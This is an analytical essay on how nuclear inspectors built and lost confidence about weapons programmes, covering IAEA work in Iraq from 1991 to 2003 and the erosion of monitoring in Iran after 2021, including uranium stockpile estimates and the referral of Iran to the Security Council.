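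Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, maintains that the IAEA had uncovered the broad extent of the programme well before Kamel defected in August 1995. Baute directed the agency's Iraq office and so had an interest in saying this, but the record of demolition supports him. By November 1992 the IAEA had destroyed most of the equipment and buildings that it ever found. After the defection it had only a small number of further items to deal with, most of which Iraq handed over. The defection mainly showed how far Iraqi scientists had got. It also allowed inspectors to talk to everyone relevant, whereas Iraq had previously tended to offer one spokesman for each technical subject.

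### How the IAEA built its picture

By Iraq's own count, in the National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), 34 IAEA teams carried out 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997, apart from routine monitoring. The inspectors compared the results with four other kinds of evidence:

- Iraqi documents. The inspectors learned how the programme numbered and filed its reports, so they could tell which ones were missing and insist on having them.
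- Foreign suppliers' records. Centrifuge specialists arrived with the serial numbers of machine tools that European companies had delivered, and looked for those particular machines.
- Interviews. These tested whether the people named in the documents had done the work described there.
- Samples. Inspectors wiped surfaces for particles, a technique they now use in other countries too.

The IAEA called the result a "technically coherent picture", because each part of a nuclear programme limits what the other parts can be. Centrifuges, for example, run on uranium hexafluoride gas. The agency found that Iraq had made this gas only on a laboratory scale, while it had made the feed for calutrons in industrial quantities. A large secret centrifuge plant would have needed a second secret plant to make the gas, with its own imports, staff and paperwork. To hide such a plant, Iraq would have had to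 remove traces of it from every other kind of evidence.

A coherent picture of the main programme is weaker evidence against activities separate from it. In an October 1997 report quoted by Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, the agency said it could not exclude an undetected duplicate of a known plant or an activity unrelated to the rest of the programme, though it judged both possibilities remote. It also reported that the investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns".

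### When the remaining doubt is acceptable

The IAEA reported in 1997 that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when inspectors try to prove the absence of easily hidden things across a whole country. It added that "the extent to which such uncertainty is acceptable is a policy judgement." Inspectors could describe the remaining uncertainty, but the Security Council had to decide whether to accept it.

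As of December 1998, the IAEA held that there were no unresolved *disarmament issues*, meaning that nothing suggested Iraq still had weapons, weapons material or the means of making it. But the agency still had *questions*, which its *Sixth consolidated report of the Director General* (1998) lists as how far Iraq had got with bomb and centrifuge design, who had offered it foreign help, and when and how it had abandoned the programme.

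The agency could go on monitoring Iraq without the answers because its monitoring plan assumed that Iraqi engineers knew how to build a bomb. If inspectors watch every suitable machine tool on that assumption, it matters less how much the engineers actually know. By October 1998 the agency had carried out almost 1,540 monitoring inspections and found nothing prohibited. The IAEA acknowledged one serious weakness in the plan, which was that Iraq would need no large plants for inspectors to find if it bought weapons material abroad.

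The Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that campaigned against proliferation, did not accept the distinction between issues and questions. In May 1998 it counted many "unresolved issues", including missing weapon components and the remaining uranium stocks. The IAEA was looking at much the same list, but the two disagreed about which items it was safe to leave open.

Iraq restricted the inspectors to declared sites in August 1998. They left in December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. The agency studied satellite images in the meantime but could not draw any conclusion about what Iraq was doing.

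### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. The new declaration Iraq submitted in December was consistent with the IAEA's account of the old programme but answered none of the questions left over from 1998. By 7 March 2003, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, its teams had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new.

The teams first checked the buildings that satellite images had shown to be new or altered since 1998 and found no nuclear work in any of them. They also drove radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres around the country and sampled its rivers. The river samples contained radioactive isotopes that Iraqi hospitals were allowed to use, which showed that the method could detect small amounts.

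The most contentious question concerned aluminium tubes. According to Albright (2003), Iraq had tried to buy over 100,000 of them, and President Bush and senior officials described them as centrifuge parts. Iraq replied that they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. To find out why the specifications had grown so exact, inspectors went through the design papers, purchase records and minutes of the committees that had run the rocket project. They found that engineers had copied the first dimensions from a few imported rockets before 1987 and changed the tolerances each time a committee tried to revive the project.

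The inspectors had also confirmed that the rocket programme existed, and centrifuge specialists judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for enrichment. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably unrelated to centrifuges. Trying to buy them still broke UN sanctions, which gave Iraq a non-nuclear reason to keep the purchases secret.

The second allegation was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. Several governments had given the IAEA documents about the supposed deal. IAEA staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They concluded that the documents were forged, and outside experts agreed. The agency warned that this did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium.

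Inspectors could not answer some questions by technical means. Iraq had moved 32 tonnes of HMX, an explosive suitable for nuclear weapons, out of sealed storage after 1998 and said that quarries had used it up. Inspectors traced the paperwork and found HMX residue at the sites named, but they had no way to measure how much had exploded there.

On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme. IAEA staff withdrew on 17 March, after 237 inspections. The agency's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) estimates that they would have needed another two to three months to offer credible assurance, which would still have carried some uncertainty.

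Whether to wait was a policy judgement of the kind the agency had described in 1997. In a simple model, a government attacks if the probability of a hidden programme exceeds C/(L + C), where L is the harm of leaving a real programme alone and C is the harm of an unnecessary war. A government that considers L nine times as great as C will attack if the probability is above 10 per cent, while one that considers them equal will attack only if it is above 50 per cent. Two governments can therefore agree on what an inspection report means and still choose differently.

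### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and its accompanying chapters are based on captured documents, site visits and long interviews with imprisoned officials, including Saddam Hussein. The table compares the Group's nuclear findings with the IAEA's.

| Subject | IAEA before the war | Survey Group in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| The old programme | No remaining physical capability to make significant amounts of weapons material (1998) | Saddam ended it in 1991, and Iraq's ability to rebuild it then decayed |
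| Revival after 1998 | No evidence or plausible indication (2003) | No evidence of concerted efforts to restart |
| Hidden remnants | Prudent to assume Iraq had kept documents and sample components (1998) | Two cases of enrichment scientists who had kept documents and technology |
| Expertise | Less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still in the successor company (2003) | Talent declined, though Iraq moved scientists to related work and raised their pay |
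| Intentions | No proof that Iraq had given up for good (2003) | Senior officials assumed Saddam would restart once sanctions ended |

The two accounts agree on every row, and the IAEA was right even about what it had been unable to find. The Survey Group's search was limited because prisoners feared prosecution and looters had emptied some sites, and the group allowed for a small possibility that weapons remained. But the American government had gone to war partly over this programme and had strong reason to want its searchers to find one.

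### Lists of unresolved items

The UN commissions reported very differently from the IAEA. In October 1997, the month the IAEA wrote of diminishing returns, UNSCOM judged that "the outstanding problems are numerous and grave", as the Acronym Institute reported. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), completed a 173-page paper, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, on 6 March 2003. It grouped the open items into 29 clusters, each ending with questions about what Iraq could do to settle them, according to UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament*.

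The difference arose partly because a 1999 Security Council resolution had told UNMOVIC to address unresolved issues and identify the key tasks. The weapons also differed, since a state needs large, unusual plants to make highly enriched uranium but can grow anthrax in equipment that also makes vaccines or pesticides. The IAEA could therefore usually conclude that an open question did not leave room for a significant capability, whereas even a small discrepancy could matter for biological weapons.

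Iraq had made the discrepancies worse in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying weapons, equipment and records. It later told the UN what it had destroyed but often could not prove it.

### Whether a gap is evidence of concealment

The strongest case for treating gaps in Iraq's accounts as concealment came from UNSCOM's work on growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, but UNSCOM could account for only 22. Iraq said the rest had gone to regional clinics, which had all burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, the media were mostly of the wrong type for diagnosis, and the packages were far too large for a clinic. Iraq later admitted to having made thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin.

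Other gaps in Iraq's accounts turned out to be weak evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq declared 157 aerial bombs filled with biological agents. The Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, leaving up to 25 unaccounted for, and doubted that the declared total was accurate. Iraq also said that it had destroyed its last hidden Scud missiles by late 1991. The UN could not verify this, but the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any.

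By Bayes' rule, a gap in a state's records is weaker evidence of hidden weapons if disarmed states often have gaps too. Suppose that 95 per cent of states that hide weapons have gaps. If only 20 per cent of disarmed states do, a gap raises the probability of hidden weapons from 50 to 83 per cent. If 80 per cent of disarmed states that have burned their records have gaps, a gap in such a state's records raises the probability only to 54 per cent. In the growth media case, UNSCOM had more evidence than a gap, because it could show that Iraq's explanation was false.

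Iraq's conduct made this reasoning very hard to apply. In March 1996 its officials kept UNSCOM inspectors, who were looking for missile parts and documents, out of a ministry building for 18 hours. The inspectors later found an incinerator burning inside. Charles Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy chairman, said that any incriminating papers had probably gone. Eight years later, as head of the Survey Group, he reported that Iraq had apparently kept no such missiles after 1991.

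Tucker also wrote that surprise inspections after 1992 had repeatedly found nothing, partly because Iraqi agents had learned the targets in advance. Kamel had recognised an interpreter working for UNSCOM's chairman as one of his own spies. The suspicion of leaks was reasonable, and inspectors could learn little from a clean result if the target had leaked. But the suspicion also meant that no result could count in Iraq's favour, and the Survey Group's findings suggest that many of these searches found nothing because Iraq had already destroyed the weapons.

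Iraqi officials kept giving the UN false information about biological agents until the war, years after Iraq had abandoned the programme. The Survey Group's explanation is that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to preserve Iraq's expertise and avoid losing face. Analysts who assumed that a state was either honest or armed did not consider that a government might have disarmed and still be lying.

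### What hindsight establishes

Comparison with the Survey Group's findings shows that the IAEA reached the right answer in 2003 and stated its doubts accurately. It does not show that the agency would have found a revived programme, because there was none, and an inspectorate that always reported "no evidence" would also have been right.

The period from 1991 to 1995 is the better test of detection, because there was something to find. Inspectors exposed the calutrons within about six weeks of their first visit and the weapons research within five months. They did not reopen the question of lasers until 1994 or learn of the crash programme until 1995. Both of these later steps followed information from other governments or a defection, and more visits to the known sites would probably not have brought them sooner. In March 2003 Hans Blix, by then head of UNMOVIC, said he would rather have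 twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors (CNN, 2003).

The IAEA also had advantages in Iraq that it has nowhere else. It could enter any building without notice, question any scientist and take away documents, and UN sanctions made it hard for Iraq to import equipment. Its success there is therefore a poor guide to what it can establish under an ordinary safeguards agreement.

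Even a correct finding in March 2003 would not have stayed correct by itself. The Survey Group judged that Saddam had held back largely because discovery would have kept sanctions in place, and that he meant to rebuild once they were lifted. The IAEA had allowed for that possibility and planned to keep inspectors in Iraq indefinitely after giving its assurance, both to deter a new programme and to continue looking for traces of the old one.

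## Iran since 2021: how confidence is lost when inspections stop

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had the kind of lasting monitoring in Iran that it had once planned for Iraq. It lost this monitoring in two stages. In February 2021, Iran withdrew the extra access that had helped inspectors look for undeclared activities. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors then also lost track of the uranium Iran had declared.

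### The monitoring that Iran accepted in 2015

Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the IAEA was to monitor uranium mining, conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and research reactors. For 25 years it would track Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for the gas that centrifuges enrich. The deal also allowed instruments that measured enrichment levels continuously and electronic seals that reported any change to inspectors at the site. Iran applied the Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and inspectors had access to the workshops that made centrifuges.

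Inspectors followed uranium from the mine and centrifuges from the workshop, so Iran could have equipped a secret enrichment plant only by setting up a second, secret supply of each. The agency had reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's centrifuges and the gas to feed them.

The first Trump administration left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

### Losing count of the centrifuges

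Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran also dropped modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. Under the older rule, a state need only send it 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA says that Iran cannot drop the newer rule on its own.

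Inspectors have had no access to the centrifuge workshops since the same month. The agency's cameras kept recording there for more than a year, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022 it made the agency take down 27 cameras. With a full set of recordings, inspectors could still have counted the centrifuge parts made in their absence, but no recordings exist from after the cameras were removed.

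Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, had already concluded that inspectors were less able to detect a diversion to undeclared sites. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, so for four years they had a good estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, but they did not know how many centrifuges Iran had made.

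### Uranium traces at places Iran had not declared

The agency investigated secret nuclear work in Iran from 2002 to 2015, and opened a new investigation in 2019 after inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. As with the samples from North Korea, particles can show that somebody handled uranium at a site, but not how much.

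On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully on these places amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, disputes this in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). He argues that a finding of non-compliance requires verifiable evidence of a breach, that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram", and that the Board closed the file on past activities in December 2015.

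He is right that nobody has shown a diversion. But the Board's finding concerned Iran's failure to explain the traces, and a state can break its duty to cooperate without diverting anything. The 2015 closure came before the new investigation, so it could not have settled what the later samples meant.

### The last estimate

The IAEA's last figures for Iran's uranium are for 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli attacks began. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this more highly enriched material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate of the 440.9 kg total was a good one. The total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant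 quantities, which is why Iran is commonly said to have had enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

PBS News reported that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By early December 2026 they had missed about 17 monthly checks in a row.

A measurement made in May remains correct for May, but without continuity of knowledge it becomes a weaker guide to the present each month. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance each month that Iran begins to divert some of the stock. After 18 months without a visit, the chance that it has done so is about 30 per cent. If inspectors came every month and never missed a diversion, the chance of an undetected one would not rise above 2 per cent. Confidence can therefore fall a long way without any new evidence against the state.

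The table shows how access shrank.

| Period | Declared uranium | Centrifuge workshops | Undeclared places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to February 2021 | Regular verification | Access | Visits under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Regular verification | None | No visits under the protocol |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Visits to undamaged facilities only | None | None |
| March to November 2026 | Visits to the Bushehr power station only | None | None |

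### From the first strikes to the memorandum

The agency stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all the declared sites, and Iran promised a report on the damaged facilities and their uranium. Iran never submitted the report, and it ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran.

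The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except for an unfinished power station. They had not seen the highly enriched uranium. On 6 February the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency again stopped its inspections. Its inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June.

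The two governments then signed an interim agreement that opened 60 days of talks. It is called the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, and Pakistan, the mediator, also signed on 17 June, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). At a minimum, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision, according to Fortune (2026), which quoted the nonproliferation analyst Andrea Stricker's objection that Iran could reverse the dilution by enriching the material again. President Trump appeared to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

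On 24 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections "will indeed take place". Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister said the same day that there were no plans to open the attacked sites. He said Iran would discuss them only as part of a final agreement and after steps to lift sanctions. Fighting soon resumed. Najafi says that the United States broke the memorandum three weeks after signing it.

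### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, as it had last done in 2006. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had found Iran in breach in June 2025, but reporting the breach to the Council required a separate resolution (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Board delayed that resolution for more than a year to give Iran time to change course.

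The referral has put little pressure on Iran so far. The Council followed the 2006 referral with demands and then sanctions, but Russia and China can now veto any new measure. President Masoud Pezeshkian said later in September that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

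The Board met again in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at Bushehr. At the end of that month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (Press TV, 2026), a report from Iranian state television.

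### Whether inspections were possible under attack

Najafi told the Board in September that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. He cited the rules of treaty law on obligations that become impossible to perform and on a fundamental change of circumstances. He pointed out that the agency had stopped inspecting in June 2025 because of the danger, and said that the loss of continuity of knowledge resulted from the war, for which Iran was not to blame.

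Four Western governments replied that safeguards could not be suspended under any circumstances. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records their joint statement, in which they cited the agency as saying that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out. This does not fully answer Najafi, who was talking about further attacks, and one of the four governments, the United States, had carried out some of the bombing.

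Iran's argument is convincing for the days of the strikes but does not explain the whole gap in inspections. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor, yet inspectors were working there by June. The comparison is not exact, because the bombed enrichment plants are more likely targets than a power station. Iran also owes the agency a written report on the damaged sites and their uranium, which it could send without letting inspectors in.

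A report listing where the uranium survived would also be a list of targets for Iran's enemies, who had already attacked twice. Kim Jong Un made the same objection to listing his own weapons. In February Iran told the agency that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations".

An honest state might therefore refuse too, which makes Iran's refusal weaker evidence of concealment than North Korea's was in 1993. If 90 per cent of states hiding something and 80 per cent of honest states would refuse in these conditions, a refusal raises the probability of concealment only from 50 to 53 per cent. But inspectors know equally little about where the uranium is, whoever is to blame for the gap.

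### An enrichment plant without an address

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnel complex. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but not whether it contained any uranium.

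Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the 60 per cent uranium was in the same tunnels, and the agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. If the diplomats are right, the plant and its most useful feed may be in the same place. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, has also pointed to another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme.

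A declaration normally gives inspectors enough information to begin checking, but this one gave only the name of a plant and a city, so they cannot check even that the plant exists as described.

### A new declaration

To restore confidence, the agency would have to establish a new baseline, an agreed starting inventory from which it could follow later changes. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, considered a complete declaration of past and current work the first requirement, and told the US Senate that it would form an "essential baseline" for monitoring (Heinonen, 2014). He also warned that ambiguity about enrichment capacity, stocks or access would lead to slippage. More recently, former officials interviewed by Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks* expected verification of the uranium to be a "heavy slog" and said that the scale and degree of access would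 be crucial.

The Board's June 2026 resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), called on Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and all the access needed to verify it. Iran would have to state the serial number, weight, enrichment and location of each cylinder of uranium it held on 12 June 2025, and what has happened to each cylinder since. It would also have to list the centrifuges and parts it has made since February 2021 and give the location of the Isfahan plant.

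Unlike in South Africa or North Korea, the agency would start with its own measurements of nearly all the 60 per cent uranium, so Iran could not lower the opening figure to hide a loss.

A cryptographic commitment like the one proposed for North Korea could reduce the danger that Iran's declaration would serve as a target list, but it would not protect a site from attack once Iran had revealed it.

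### Measuring what survived

Inspectors would next look for the cylinders. Where a seal was intact, they could rely on the earlier measurement. They would weigh the other cylinders, measure their enrichment from outside and take samples. If Iran had moved the gas into new containers, the total amount of uranium-235 should still match the earlier total.

Inspectors should compare individual cylinders with the old list before Iran dilutes any of the uranium. Mixing 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium with natural uranium would produce about six tonnes at 5 per cent, and the comparison would no longer be possible.

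A complete new measurement makes up for the months without inspections, but only for the uranium that inspectors find. If all 440.9 kg were there, it would not matter where it had been in the meantime, but any missing uranium would need an explanation.

### Reconstructing the centrifuges and their output

The centrifuges are harder because the agency has no verified count from June 2025 to compare with a new one. A research group estimated that strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan knocked out nearly 22,000 of them (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Inspectors would first estimate how many rotors, the spinning tubes inside the machines, Iran made after February 2021, using workshop logs, purchases of carbon fibre and special steel, and interviews. They would then subtract the machines they could see, the wreckage they could count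 and the rotors that Iran said had failed. The remainder would be the possible hidden stock.

A small error in this sum matters a great deal. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and an advanced Iranian centrifuge delivers about five a year. A linked group of 174 centrifuges is less than 1 per cent of 22,000, but it delivers about 870 units a year. The table shows how long such a group would need to produce one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It ignores the time needed to start the machines and to reconnect them between stages.

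| Starting material | Separative work needed | Time for 174 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 units | About 6 years |
| 5 per cent | 1,100 units | About 15 months |
| 60 per cent | 60 units | About 26 days |

The calculation assumes that the leftover uranium contains 0.3, 1 and 20 per cent uranium-235 respectively.

Surviving centrifuges are therefore dangerous mainly if some of the enriched uranium is also missing. If inspectors found all the 60 per cent material, the quickest route would be closed. They would still have to account for the 5 per cent uranium, because this group of centrifuges would need only about 620 kg of the 6,024 kg that Iran had before the strikes.

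The amount of missing feed would also limit how much a hidden plant could have produced. If 100 kg of the 60 per cent uranium were unaccounted for, the plant could have made about two significant quantities from it, however many centrifuges it had.

### Allowing for uranium lost in the strikes

Some uranium may lie under collapsed tunnels in intact cylinders, and workers could dig it out. Broken cylinders are a bigger problem because the gas reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a solid on floors, rubble and soil. South African officials had to explain a similar loss after the accident at their pilot plant, but there the uranium had stayed inside the pipes.

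Suppose inspectors find and measure 240 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, and Iran says the other 200 kg was lost in wrecked halls. Inspectors sample the debris and estimate the amount with a standard error of 20 per cent, or 40 kg. Those 40 kg would contain 24 kg of uranium-235, about one significant quantity. By the rule for material balances, inspectors could then reliably detect a diversion only if it exceeded three significant quantities.

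More samples would reduce this error only up to a point, because some of the dust has blown away or been cleared since June 2025. The remaining uncertainty would exist even if Iran were honest, but Iran could also use it to hide diverted material. It will probably grow the longer inspectors wait to take samples.

### Which gaps could be closed

| Gap | What could close it | What would probably remain |
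|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium in intact cylinders | New weights and measurements | Very little |
| Uranium scattered by the strikes | Excavation and debris samples | Possibly several significant quantities |
| The Isfahan plant | Its location, design and a visit | Whether Iran had removed sealed cylinders or machines |
| Centrifuges made since February 2021 | Workshop records, purchases, interviews, wreckage | A margin that could include a small plant |
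| Traces at undeclared places | An explanation that fits the samples, with documents | Whatever the destroyed or missing evidence would have shown |
| Secret sites | The Additional Protocol, foreign intelligence, satellite images | The doubt that exists in every country |

Isfahan shows why access alone would not always be enough. Inspectors could wipe surfaces in the plant for uranium particles and learn whether anyone had enriched uranium there. But if Iran had only stored sealed cylinders or unused centrifuges in the tunnels and then taken them away, they might have left no trace.

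The agency had no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years before 2002, but most of the dangerous material and equipment was already gone when they left. Iran still had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium when inspectors could no longer verify it. Even with full access, the agency would have to account for that uranium before it could rely on anything else in a new declaration.
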